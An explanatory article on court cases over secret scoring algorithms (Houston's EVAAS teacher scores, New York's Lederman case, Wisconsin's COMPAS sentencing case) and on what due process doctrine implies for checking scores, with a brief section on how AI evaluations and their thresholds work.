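# Lawsuits over secret scoring algorithms and what they imply for contestable AI evaluation

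## What the law asks of a secret score

A secret score is a rating that someone uses to make a decision while withholding its formula, code, data or threshold from the party it rates. Governments and companies have used such scores to dismiss teachers, sentence offenders, set care budgets, refuse credit and appraise medicines. Some of the people and firms rated have sued, usually asking for the reasons, the data and some way to show that the score is wrong. In 2026 the AI industry made the same complaint after the US government, without disclosing its grounds, restricted AI models and a company that builds them.

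Most of the cases are American, and many depend on procedural due process, a constitutional rule that the government must give notice and a fair hearing before it takes a person's life, liberty or property. The Supreme Court gave the rule its modern form in the 1970s, largely in disputes over welfare and disability payments, and judges have since had to apply it to algorithms.

### How a score becomes a decision

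A typical scoring system works in four steps. It takes in data about someone (the inputs), applies a formula, produces a score, and compares the score with a threshold, the point at which a consequence follows. An invented case will make this concrete. Ruth Hale cannot manage alone at home, and her state pays for an aide. Once a year a nurse rates how much help she needs with eating (E), moving about (M), dressing (D) and bathing (B), each from 0 to 4. Software then computes

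score = 5E + 3M + 2D + 2B

A person who scores 30 or more gets 40 hours of care a week, and anyone who scores lower gets 24. Last year the nurse gave Hale a 2 for eating and a 3 for everything else, so her score was 10 + 9 + 6 + 6 = 31. Her condition is the same this year, but a clerk typed a 1 for eating, which lowered her score to 26. Hale then got a letter cutting her care to 24 hours a week.

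The mistake here is in the inputs, and Hale would catch it at once if anyone showed her the nurse's form. Later mistakes are harder to spot. If a programmer had entered the weight for eating as 3 instead of 5, Hale would score 27 even with the right ratings. Software may also round a score, or sort it into a band, and lose a distinction that mattered. The threshold is a choice, perhaps made to fit a budget, and a single point there makes a difference of 16 hours a week. An agency can withhold any of this information. It might publish the formula but not the threshold, or release both but not the ratings. Where a formula ranks people against each other, other people's data are also inputs, which gives the agency a privacy reason for refusing to disclose them.

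The typing error and the wrong weight are both failures of calculation accuracy. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith defined the idea in a footnote to *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a ruling of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas about teachers who could not check the scores that threatened their jobs. A score is accurate in this sense if properly working software computed it from the right data using the vendor's own algorithm. It is valid if, when correctly computed, it measures what its makers claim it measures. Suppose a neighbour of Hale's has dementia. He can eat, walk, dress and wash with very little help, but he leaves the stove on and wanders out at night. The nurse rates him correctly, the software works, and he scores 4. His score is accurate but nearly worthless as a measure of how much care he needs.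 Nobody would discover this by recomputing the score; they would have to compare many people's scores with some independent measure of need.

### What due process protects

Hale must first show that the due process rule applies to her, and it binds only government. The Fifth Amendment covers the federal government and the Fourteenth covers the states, with the same limits. A private lender that refuses credit based on a secret score therefore owes the applicant nothing under either amendment, and any duty must come from a statute.

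She also needs a protected interest in liberty or property. The Constitution Annotated's *Fourteenth Amendment* (2022), an official commentary on Supreme Court doctrine, explains that the person must have "a legitimate claim of entitlement", not just a need or a hope, and that the claim must come from an existing rule or understanding, such as a state statute. The Court drew this distinction in 1972 in the cases of two college teachers. One had a one-year contract that his university declined to renew, and it owed him no hearing because nothing in its rules promised him another. The other had no formal tenure, but he had a protected interest because his college's understandings with its staff amounted to tenure. Hale seems to have a protected interest too. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court treated welfare benefits as a statutory entitlement for people who qualify, and a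 programme that promises 40 hours to anyone scoring 30 looks much the same.

Damage to reputation alone is a weaker basis for a claim. In 1976 the Supreme Court rejected a due process claim from a man whose name and photograph the police had circulated to merchants on a list of "active shoplifters". An official bad rating may therefore not be enough by itself, and the person or company generally has to show that the rating also affected a legal right or benefit.

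When a protected interest is at stake, the government must give notice and then a hearing before an impartial decision-maker. The recipient must be able to work out from the notice what the government proposes and how to prevent it. For teachers facing dismissal, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas applied a standard from a 1970 appeal, which requires the school to give the cause in "sufficient detail so as to enable him to show any error". A letter giving Hale only the number 26 would fail that standard, because she could not tell from it whether anyone had mistyped a rating. In *Goldberg*, the U.S. Supreme Court required a hearing before welfare payments stopped, with a chance to confront adverse witnesses and present evidence in person. The Court also said that the decision-maker should have had no part in the decision under review, and should state the reasons and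 evidence behind the outcome.

How far this reaches into the underlying data is not fully settled. In 1959 the Court said in passing that when an official action seriously injures someone and depends on findings of fact, the government must disclose the evidence used to prove its case. But according to the Constitution Annotated, the Court has never directly decided when due process requires discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence, in civil or administrative proceedings. The government may also act first and hold the hearing later when delay would endanger the public, as when it seizes contaminated food. National security can narrow disclosure further, a limit that bears on the government's supply-chain designation of the AI developer Anthropic.

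The right to a hearing may not extend to a formula's validity, because an agency ordinarily doesn't have to give anyone an individual hearing on a rule of general application. If the state adopted Hale's formula by regulation, she could dispute her own ratings at a hearing, but she would probably have no constitutional right to a hearing on whether eating should count five times. Her neighbour's complaint is about the formula itself. To challenge it under the Constitution, he would have to try substantive due process, which limits what government may do regardless of the procedure it follows. A court would ask only whether the state could rationally think the formula served its purpose, a test governments usually pass.

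### The *Mathews* test

How much process the government owes, and when, depends on a balancing test that the US Supreme Court set out in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had drawn disability benefits since 1968, originally for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him that his disability appeared to have ended. It gave its reasons and offered him time to send more evidence. He replied that it had described his back condition wrongly and already had enough to establish his disability. When the agency confirmed its decision, he sued, arguing that he was due a full hearing before the payments stopped and not just afterwards. The Court ruled against him by six votes to two, after weighing:

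- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away by mistake, and the probable value of extra safeguards
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards

On the private interest, the majority reasoned that Eldridge would get full back pay if he won, and that disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on financial need. It conceded that the wait for a decision could exceed a year. It thought a live hearing would do little to reduce the risk of error, because these decisions mostly rested on doctors' written reports. On cost, it expected nearly everyone to ask for a hearing if payments continued in the meantime. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, called the argument about limited hardship speculative. The Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture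 to repossession, and the whole family was sleeping in one bed.

The result in *Mathews* favours governments, but some of the reasoning is less helpful to an agency with a secret score. The majority accepted a hearing after the cut partly because a claimant's representative could read everything the agency had relied on, and the agency had to give its reasons and summarise its evidence before the cut. Without that open file, *Mathews* is a much weaker precedent for the government. The U.S. Supreme Court also judged the risk of error over the general run of cases, so the error rate of the whole system matters more than one bad result, and outsiders have little chance of estimating that rate when the score is secret. Even in *Mathews*, the parties' figures for how often the agency's decisions were overturned ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions they counted.

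Hale would do better than Eldridge. She needs care this week, and a payment next spring will not give her back the meals and baths she missed. The risk of a typing error is real, and she can't detect one from her letter. A one-page worksheet with her ratings, the weights and the threshold would catch it. An oral hearing without the worksheet would help her much less. The worksheet would cost the government almost nothing, but keeping her care at 40 hours a week until her hearing would cost more. If care costs $25 an hour and an appeal takes eight weeks, the extra 16 hours a week would cost 16 × 25 × 8 = $3,200, and the state would also pay this for people whose cuts were correct. A court would very likely order the worksheet. It might well order continued care too, since Hale looks more like the welfare recipients in *Goldberg* than like Eldridge, but that would depend on how poor she is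 and how quickly the state hears appeals.

### Explanation, access and challenge

People who object to a secret score often ask for "transparency", which can mean several things. They may want an explanation, which would tell Hale that her care fell because her rating for eating went down. They may want access to the data and method so that they can replicate the score, recomputing it independently from the same data by the same method. Hale would need only the worksheet, but a more complicated system might require the source code and everyone else's data. Or they may want a chance to challenge the score before someone with the power to change it.

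A person can get any one of these without the others. If Hale gets only an explanation, she has to take it on trust, and a general description of the method ("the score reflects your need for help with daily living") would not even point her to the eating item. With access alone, she could prove the mistake, but nobody would have to act on it. A hearing alone is roughly what the Houston teachers had, who could cross-examine witnesses but could not recompute their scores. In Hale's case, a specific explanation is enough because she knows how much help she needs to eat. If the error had been a wrong weight in the code, an official could have explained her score sincerely and she still would not have learned of the error.

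### Why vendors keep formulas secret

Often the agency cannot hand over the formula because a private vendor owns it and claims it as a trade secret. Under the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), formulas, methods, programs and code can qualify as trade secrets if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep them secret. They must also have economic value because others who could profit from them do not know them and cannot readily find them out by proper means. *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction from the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, lists actual secrecy as a separate element, so a vendor cannot claim a formula that is already common knowledge. Companies keep such information confidential because secrecy gives them a commercial advantage, according to the legal treatise chapter *§ 5.01 Introduction* (2020).

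Vendors also resist even partial disclosure because it can help others work out the formula, and the statute does not count reverse engineering as an improper means of learning a secret. Hale's formula has four weights, so four claimants who pooled their ratings and scores could normally solve four equations to recover them all, as could a rival company with the same figures. Real systems are far harder to reverse engineer, but releasing inputs and scores still reveals something about how they work.

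Whether a state may cut Hale's care based on a formula it cannot show her is a constitutional question, and none of this settles it. The statutory definition helps determine when someone has wrongly taken or used another's secret. As a middle course, courts can issue a protective order, which lets named people, such as Hale's lawyer and a statistician, inspect confidential material if they keep it confidential. That can work well in a lawsuit, but it does little for the many people who get a letter and never hire a lawyer.

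### What an AI evaluation is

An AI evaluation is a set of tests run on an AI system to measure a capability, a risk or the strength of its safeguards. Draft guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, divides the work into three stages, as Princeton University researchers describe in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026): evaluators decide what they want to know and choose the questions or tasks, run the system on them, then analyse and report the results. In automated evaluations software marks the answers, and the marker is often another language model, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), so errors can come from the marking as well as from the questions. The result has consequences once somebody attaches a threshold to it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that developers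 and regulators use capability evaluations to determine whether a system is safe to deploy. A regulator might, for example, certify a model that gives no useful help with building a weapon, and block one that scores above a set level or restrict it to approved customers. Evaluators also have a non-commercial reason for secrecy, because a model that has trained on the test questions can score well without having the ability. They therefore withhold some questions from developers as held-out test items, as in a NIST programme that PYMNTS reported on in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Methods for checking such scores are new. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its 2026 request for comments on the draft guidance, NIST wrote that consistent practices to support validity, transparency and reproducibility "are only beginning to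 emerge".

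## Houston teachers and the value-added score they could not check

The Houston school district was one of the largest in the United States, with more than 215,000 students at the time, according to Courthouse News. In 2010 it began moving to what it called a "data driven" appraisal system, which judged teachers on instructional practice, professional expectations and student performance. Where the district had enough test data, it measured student performance with a value-added model, which is meant to estimate how much a teacher contributed to students' results, apart from other influences. The district licensed its model, the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), from the software company SAS, which kept the code and much of the method secret. The local union, the Houston Federation of Teachers, sued in 2014 together with a group of teachers.

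### From test results to a rating

Leaving out the complications, the calculation began with a subtraction for each grade or course:

EVAAS score = average growth of the teacher's students − average growth across the state

Growth here means improvement on standardised tests, so a teacher whose students start and finish with low marks can still score well. The next step was to divide by the standard error, a measure of how far chance could have thrown the estimate off:

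Teacher Gain Index = EVAAS score ÷ standard error

A teacher with 15 students will usually have a larger standard error than one with 150, because two students' low scores can shift a small group's average. The index therefore combines the size of a shortfall with the precision of the estimate. Suppose Allen's students fall 3 points short of the state average, with a standard error of 1, while Brook's fall 6 points short, with a standard error of 4. Allen's index is −3 and Brook's is −1.5, so Allen gets the worse rating even though Brook's students fell twice as far behind.

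The index then determined one of five ratings, which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas listed in its opinion:

| Teacher Gain Index | Rating |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | Well above |
| 1 up to 2 | Above |
| −1 up to 1 | No detectable difference |
| −2 up to −1 | Below |
| Less than −2 | Well below |

A difference of 0.04 points in students' average growth can move a teacher from "below" to "well below". For a teacher with a standard error of 2 points, a shortfall of 3.98 points gives an index of −1.99 and a rating of "below", while a shortfall of 4.02 points gives −2.01 and "well below". The district also used −2 as the cut-off for calling a teacher ineffective. Jesse Rothstein, a Berkeley professor and expert witness for the teachers, wrote that there was "no meaningful difference" between index values of −1.99 and −2.01.

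Judge Harry Mattice (2016) explained what such numbers mean in *Trout v. Knox County Board of Education*, a case about Tennessee's value-added scores, which SAS also produced. An index of −1 gives about 68% confidence that a teacher's students grew more slowly than average, and −2 gives about 95%. A teacher whose students actually grow at the average rate still has about a 2.3% chance of scoring below −2 if the errors are normally distributed. Among 1,000 such teachers, about 23 would land in the bottom band in a given year, even without any typing mistake or software fault.

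### What the district did with the scores

From 2012 to 2014, student performance made up 50% of a teacher's appraisal. In 2014–15 the district cut it to 30%, with 50% for instructional practice and 20% for professional expectations. By Houston ISD's figures, only 35% of teachers got a student performance rating in 2012–13, and 43% in 2014–15. The teachers alleged that the district made supervisors bring their classroom ratings into line with the value-added scores. The district denied it, and the evidence conflicted. If the teachers were right, the scores mattered more than their official weight suggests, and the classroom observations were not much of an independent check.

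In 2012 the district changed its personnel policy to make insufficient student growth, "as reflected by value-added data", a ground for not renewing a contract. It also set a goal of retaining no more than 15% of teachers with ineffective ratings, and judged principals partly on whether the district met it. The share of teachers it considered ineffective who left rose from 20.3% in the 2011–12 school year to 24.4% and then 25.6% in the next two, still far short of the 85% the goal implied.

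The district maintained that it had not dismissed anyone solely for a low score. The union's president, Zeph Capo, reviewed its documents and identified 12 members whose permanent contracts the district had moved to end for that reason. All of them resigned, retired or accepted reassignment before any termination hearing, so no hearing officer examined their scores. The district confirmed sending four teachers letters that said the board had accepted a recommendation to terminate them for poor student progress or growth "as reflected by value-added scores".

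### Why a teacher could not check the score

The district could not check the scores either. SAS calculated them and refused to give the district its algorithms, and the district admitted that it neither audited the results nor paid anyone else to do so. The district gave each teacher a general description of the method, a guide to reading the reports, and a list of the teacher's students showing what share of each student's instruction was credited to that teacher. It conceded that teachers could not recompute their scores from this information. The teachers' expert could not recompute them either, despite seeing far more of the computer code than any teacher could.

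If someone did find a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it. It explained in an FAQ that SAS would have to rerun the analysis for the whole district. The district would have to pay again, and every other teacher's report might change.

An invented example with five classes shows why. Their average growth is 5, 7, 8, 8 and 12 points, so the overall average is 8. Carter teaches the class that grew by 5, which is 3 points below the overall average. With a standard error of 2, her index is −1.5, or "below". Suppose a clerk enters the last class's growth as 22 instead of 12. The overall average rises to 10, Carter is now 5 points below it, and her index drops to −2.5, or "well below". She could not find the mistake by checking her own students' results, because it is in another class's data.

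Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith called this the system's "house-of-cards fragility" and concluded that a teacher could not verify her own score without the data behind everyone else's. The logic is sound, although one wrong entry would change a statewide average much less than an average of five classes, and would matter mainly to teachers close to a cut-off. Smith had no estimate of how often SAS made mistakes and identified no teacher whose score it had miscalculated. He relied on the fact that mistakes could happen and that nobody outside SAS could detect them.

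### The ruling and the drug-test precedent

The district had asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute and the law favours the party asking. Smith first had to decide whether the teachers had a protected interest. Most did, because those with permanent contracts could lose their jobs only for good cause and the others had a right to theirs until their current contracts ended.

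The district answered that a plaintiff must first lose something. It cited a case in which a man sued a former district attorney for conspiring to murder him and won no damages, because an accomplice had tipped off the FBI and the plot failed. Smith replied that this rule applied to claims for damages. The teachers wanted an injunction, a court order to stop the district from using the scores in dismissals, and a realistic threat of loss was enough for that.

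Texas law already gave teachers facing dismissal a hearing, but the parties disputed whether the hearing was much use without the data. To decide this, Smith turned to a 1982 decision about cocaine tests, which bound him because it came from the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas.

In 1980 a supervisor suspected James Banks and Harold Faulkner, air traffic controllers in Fort Worth, of using drugs, and they agreed to give urine samples. A private laboratory reported traces of cocaine, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) dismissed them. Their lawyer asked for the samples to have them retested, but the laboratory had thrown them away. The FAA argued that the men could still criticise the laboratory's general methods and cross-examine its director. Judge Jerre Williams (1982), in *James Banks and Harold E. Faulkner v. Federal Aviation Administration*, rejected this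 argument. He reasoned that the director would obviously be a hostile witness and that the test was the only real evidence, so the men needed a chance to test the samples themselves. He added that the FAA could not blame the private laboratory, because the agency could have had the samples kept for years at little cost. The court threw out the test results, reversed the dismissals and left the agency to decide whether new hearings were worthwhile.

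Smith held that Houston's teachers were in the same position, because the descriptions they had received, like the account of general laboratory methods in *Banks*, could not be used to verify an individual result. He thought their case was stronger in one respect, because a urine test detects a physical substance by a routine and accepted method, while academics still disagreed vigorously about whether value-added models could measure teachers' effectiveness.

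The district also argued that teachers had no right to replicate their scores "down to the last decimal point". Smith pointed out that SAS reported scores to two decimal places and that a hundredth of a point could change a rating. The district then said a hearing officer could treat the score as one factor among several, much as the Wisconsin Supreme Court had allowed for risk scores in sentencing in *State v. Loomis*. Smith wrote that it "beggars belief" that a hearing officer would feel free to ignore the score, given the district's retention goal and its new ground for non-renewal.

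The district argued that due process did not entitle the teachers to "put SAS out of business" by exposing its trade secrets. Smith agreed, but said that those secrets did not entitle the district to violate its employees' rights. He wrote that if a public agency violates due process by using a secret algorithm for high-stakes decisions, the remedy is to end the policy and leave the trade secret intact. SAS could then keep its code secret, and the district could keep using the scores for other purposes, but not to dismiss teachers.

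This goes further than *Banks*. The controllers wanted back their urine samples, which any competent laboratory could have tested by its own method, and *Banks* did not give them a right to the laboratory's instruments. A teacher who took all the test data to another statistician would get an estimate from a different model. It might differ from the SAS score because of the choice of model and not because of a mistake. To find a miscalculation, she would need SAS's method as well as the data.

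Judges have also disagreed about how much retesting *Banks* requires. In *Grimsrud v. Department of Transportation* (2018), another air traffic controller had tested positive for cocaine. The agency had split his sample, and at his request a different laboratory tested the second half, which was also positive. He wanted further tests, including one to establish whether the urine was his. The full U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit declined to rehear the case. Judge Alan Lourie, concurring, wrote that "Due process does not require unlimited testing" and that the second test satisfied *Banks* in any case. Judge Pauline Newman dissented, arguing that *Banks* entitled an employee to the sample itself.

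If Lourie is right, a school district might meet its obligations by having an independent firm recompute a disputed score under a confidentiality agreement, without giving the teacher any code. Houston offered no such check, so Smith did not have to decide whether one would be enough.

### Why the other claims failed

The teachers also argued, under substantive due process, that the scores were too poor a measure to use at all. They said that EVAAS was biased against teachers of certain types and sizes of class, and that its results were volatile, changed with the choice of model or test, and often disagreed with other measures of good teaching. Smith rejected this challenge to the scores' validity because the district needed only a rational basis for using them. Rothstein, the teachers' own expert, had conceded that there was pretty good evidence that a teacher's score correlated with that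 teacher's effect on test results. Smith also drew on three recent decisions from other parts of the country, all against teachers.

In *Kim Cook v. Gary Chartrand* (2015), better known as *Cook v. Bennett*, Judge Jill Pryor wrote the federal appeals court opinion rejecting Florida teachers' challenge to their evaluations. Florida had designed its model for teachers of English and mathematics, but school districts used it for nearly all teachers. An art teacher's rating could depend on her students' English and mathematics results, and some teachers were rated on students they had never taught. The teachers conceded that officials could reasonably believe that a good teacher improves results across a school and that the model could detect this. That concession defeated their claim, because the test the court applied does not require a state to produce any evidence for its policy. Pryor accepted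 that the scheme had "led to some unfair results".

A measure can still fail. Pryor contrasted Florida's model with a Mississippi school's rule, struck down in 1972, that required teachers to reach a minimum score on a graduate school entrance exam. Nobody disputed that the exam could not predict how well someone would teach.

*Wagner et al v. Haslam et al* (2015), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee, concerned a similar use of school-wide scores. The teachers criticised the individual scores at length but did not challenge them under the Constitution. Judge Aleta Trauger suggested that it might be irrational to judge Tennessee teachers by the test results of students in Arizona, or by whether Nashville's baseball team had a winning season. She dismissed the claims against every defendant that had requested dismissal.

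In *Trout*, two Knox County teachers had missed bonuses of up to $2,000. Mark Taylor's score was based on 22 of his 142 students, because the rest were taking an advanced course that the state test did not cover. When he complained, the county said his concern did not meet the definition of a grievance. State policy let teachers dispute only whether the data attached to them was correct. According to Lisa Trout's complaint, a counsellor had entered her students' results without her knowledge, and the deadline to object had passed by the time she found out.

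Mattice dismissed both cases, mainly because a bonus was not a protected interest. He added that a score with 68% confidence must be rational, since a civil court can decide a case on 51%. The comparison is loose because a confidence level describes random error in the estimate, not whether the model is biased or, as in Taylor's case, leaves out most of a teacher's students. Mattice called the teachers' concerns about imprecision "not unfounded" (Chalkbeat, *Federal judge dismisses TEA lawsuit challenging TVAAS in teacher bonuses*, 2016), but said that judges could not second-guess the legislature's choice.

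Smith reached the same conclusion about EVAAS. He wrote that even if all the teachers' criticisms were correct, the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools".

The teachers' vagueness claim failed because the district had told them that they could lose their jobs over a low score and had explained in general terms what the score measured. A rule is unconstitutionally vague if it sets no real standard, and Smith did not think a rule was vague because it was unfair or prone to error. The teachers based their equal protection claim on the alleged pressure to match classroom ratings to the scores. Smith could not see how that pressure sorted teachers into groups, and said the system would pass the rational basis test anyway.

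### The settlement

Smith's ruling was narrow. He denied the district's request for summary judgment on one claim, which let that claim go to trial, but he did not issue an injunction or find that any particular dismissal was unlawful. A trial court's decision does not bind other judges, and no appeals court reviewed this one. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016, but the case continued because the district was still considering value-added models, including EVAAS.

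The two sides settled that October. The district agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using "unverifiable" value-added scores as a basis for termination, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*. The promise applies as long as a teacher is "unable to independently test or challenge the score", according to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the union's national parent, the AFT. The district also agreed to set up a panel of staff and officials to advise on appraisals.

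The settlement's wording would allow value-added dismissals again if a vendor opened its method to checking. Capo said that in practice the settlement ended these dismissals in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. The promise covers only termination, so the district could still use a secret score to set pay. The union has more recently fought over pay. In 2025 a county judge partly blocked the district's plan to distribute raises by performance, in a suit brought under state law, according to Texas AFT's *Houston Federation of Teachers Secures Court Victory in Pay-for-Performance Dispute*.

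A New Mexico court had suspended all consequences of value-added scores until the state could prove that its system was reliable, valid and fair, according to Audrey Amrein-Beardsley in *New Mexico’s Motion for Summary Judgment, Following Houston’s Precedent-Setting Ruling*. She was an expert witness for the Houston teachers and is a longstanding critic of these models. The court's approach is tougher on the government than Smith's, because under his reasoning a district could keep using a poor measure as long as teachers could check the arithmetic.

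### A New York teacher attacks the score itself

Sheri Lederman, who had taught in the Great Neck district on Long Island since 1997, challenged the measure and won. New York gave her 14 out of 20 for student growth in 2012–13 and 1 out of 20 the next year, lowering her rating from "effective" to "ineffective". Her students had hardly changed as a group. In both years, more than 60% met the state standard in English and more than two-thirds met it in mathematics, compared with a state average of 31%. The state offered no way to appeal, so she sued.

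The state's witnesses replied that she was confusing achievement with growth. Her students got high marks, but 26 out of 32 had done less well than similar students elsewhere. This was a reasonable point, and it meant that pass rates alone could not prove the score wrong. Lederman's side answered that children at the top of the scale have almost no room to grow. One of her students had been in the top percentile the year before, and the model predicted a score of 399 in mathematics. The child got 64 questions right and two wrong, for a score of 377, and Lederman received 27 out of 100 for that child's growth.

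Her experts also objected to how the state turned growth scores into ratings. The state fixed the proportions in advance, so 7% of teachers would be rated "ineffective" every year, however much its children improved. Houston's bands had no quotas, but they also compared teachers with a state average, so progress shared by every class would not have raised anyone's score.

Justice Roger McDonough (2016), in *Matter of Lederman v King*, found Lederman's score arbitrary and capricious, which in New York means officials acted "without sound basis in reason or regard to the facts". He thought the fixed proportions were the strongest point against the state. He also cited evidence of bias against teachers with very strong or very weak students, the limited room for strong students to improve, her small classes, and the unexplained fall in her score from 14 to 1.

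The legal test made a large difference. In *Cook* the teachers had to rule out every conceivable justification for the policy, while in New York the state's failure to explain why Lederman's score fell from 14 to 1 counted against it. She could show from the results that something was wrong, so she did not need to replicate her score. But she needed statements from seven expert witnesses, and the size of the drop helped her case. A teacher with a steady but slightly wrong score would have had little evidence.

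This appeared to be the first time a court had sided with a teacher over evaluation methods, according to Education Week (2016). But McDonough struck out only one score for one year. He declined to rule on the growth model as a whole because the state had by then created an appeal procedure and suspended the use of the scores in employment decisions until after 2018–19. He also refused to unseal the confidential records. Lederman's rating had returned to "effective" the year after she scored 1.

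## Sentencing by risk score: State v. Loomis

The Houston school district's argument that a value-added score was only one factor among several came from a Wisconsin criminal case. In early 2013, Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected with a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. Loomis said he had only driven the car afterwards, and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, a corrections officer wrote a background report on him and attached his results from COMPAS, a commercial program that scores people's risk of reoffending. He scored as high risk on every measure.

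Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under earlier supervision, and the risk scores. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision, out of a maximum of 17 and a half years in total. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of COMPAS violated due process. He easily showed a protected interest, since prison takes away liberty. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), with Justice Ann Walsh Bradley writing the main opinion.

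### What COMPAS reports

Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place, supervise and treat offenders. The program uses a person's criminal file and an interview to assess the risk of recidivism, or reoffending. It reports this risk as a chart with three bars, for pretrial, general and violent recidivism, each on a scale of 1 to 10. Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) defines the bands for a related scale, on failure to appear in court, as low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) and high (8 to 10).

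These numbers are ranks. A 7 means, roughly, that a person's underlying score is higher than those of 60% to 70% of a comparison group, called the norm group. According to Northpointe's *FAQ Document* (2012), a customer could choose a norm group of people under community supervision, jail populations, prison inmates or a mixture. The choice can change a person's rank substantially. Suppose Dean's underlying score is higher than those of 65% of prison inmates and 85% of people under community supervision. He is a 7 (medium) against the first group and a 9 (high) against the second. Wisconsin had been using the mixed group when *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, a draft report based on about 21,000 of the state's own assessments, examined which norm group was best. Loomis's expert witness, David Thompson, testified that a sentencing judge did not know whether the comparison population came from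 Wisconsin, New York or California.

Turning a rank into a forecast requires counting how many people with each score went on to reoffend. DCJS, New York State's criminal justice agency, did this for people on probation in 2012. Police rearrested 9.1% of those who scored 1, and the share rose steadily to 64.1% of those who scored 10. About 36% of people with the highest possible score were therefore not rearrested, and the score gives no way to distinguish them from those who were. The agency put the scale's accuracy at 0.71 on a standard measure. This means that if you pick at random one person who was rearrested and one who wasn't, the first will have the higher score about 71% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% by chance.

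That helps an agency decide how to spread its probation officers over thousands of people, but it is much less informative about one man. Wisconsin's corrections department warned that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and past failures under supervision would score medium or high for violence even if he had never committed a violent offence.

Loomis could see the three bars showing his risk scores and a list of 21 questions, mostly about his criminal history, with his answers. The answers listed, for example, 12 arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. Northpointe withheld how the program weighed the answers and turned them into scores because it considered the method a trade secret.

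### Three arguments and three answers

Loomis mainly argued that using the score violated his due process right to be sentenced on accurate information. In 1977 the US Supreme Court threw out a Florida death sentence because the judge had relied partly on a report the defence had not seen, and Wisconsin's appeals court later extended the principle to ordinary background reports. Loomis said that seeing three bars without the weights behind them left him in much the same position as a defendant who had not seen the report.

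Bradley disagreed, because in the earlier cases the judge had read something that the defendant had not, whereas Horne and Loomis had the same document. Loomis could check the answers against his own record and use other evidence to argue that the scores were wrong. This addresses the unfairness of letting the judge see more than the defendant. But Loomis also complained that nobody in the courtroom could check the calculation, and having the same document as the judge does little to help him with that.

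The evidence on validity was mixed. New York had found COMPAS satisfactory. A 2007 review for California's prison department found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending among the state's offenders. A 2010 California study found that the general scale met the conventional standard but the violence scale did not. Wisconsin had not completed a study of its own. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate it did white defendants, which Northpointe disputed. Bradley wrote that the court was in no position to judge the research. Loomis also claimed that COMPAS would fail the test for scientific evidence at trial, but the court did not address this because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing.

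Loomis's second argument was that a score built from group data could not produce an individualized sentence. Bradley accepted that letting the score decide the sentence would raise due process problems, but she thought it gave the judge more complete information when used alongside other evidence. She expected judges to depart from the score when it did not fit the person, as Wisconsin's corrections staff were supposed to do in about 10% of cases. Her answer is easier to accept given that a judge's own hunch about an offender also comes from experience of other offenders. But corrections staff can override a score sensibly only if they know what it has left out.

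The third argument concerned gender. Because COMPAS's method was secret, the two sides disagreed about how it used gender. Loomis believed that it treated being male as a risk factor. The state believed that it scored men and women alike and then compared each with a norm group of the same sex. The first method would raise Loomis's score, while the second might well lower it, because he would be compared only with other men, who as a group reoffend more than women. Bradley did not decide which account was right. She held that considering gender made the scores more accurate and that, in any case, Loomis had not shown that Horne relied on his gender. Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, which might have led to closer scrutiny.

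### The limits and the warnings

The court restricted how judges could use COMPAS. They may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be, and the scores may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can be supervised safely in the community. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Bradley took the first two limits from the corrections department's instructions, which were in Loomis's background report. She reasoned that sentences are also meant to punish and deter, and that a forecast of reoffending does not measure how much punishment someone deserves.

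The rules are hard to apply together. The court allowed judges to use a low score to divert someone from prison, and to consider any score when deciding whether supervision would be safe. But a judge who decides that supervision is unsafe will usually send the person to prison. Horne had mentioned the scores in the same sentence that ruled out probation. Christopher Slobogin of Vanderbilt Law School called the opinion one of the most sophisticated judicial treatments of these tools to date, but told ProPublica that a high score would still make a minimum sentence "much less likely".

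The court also required every background report containing COMPAS scores to list these limits and give five warnings:

- Northpointe has used its claim of secrecy to withhold how the program weighs factors and determines scores.
- The scores come from group data, so they identify high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
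- The program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

Horne had seen the department's instructions but not these warnings. The court upheld the sentence anyway because Horne had given the scores "little or no weight". At a hearing after sentencing, he had said that he would have imposed the same sentence without them.

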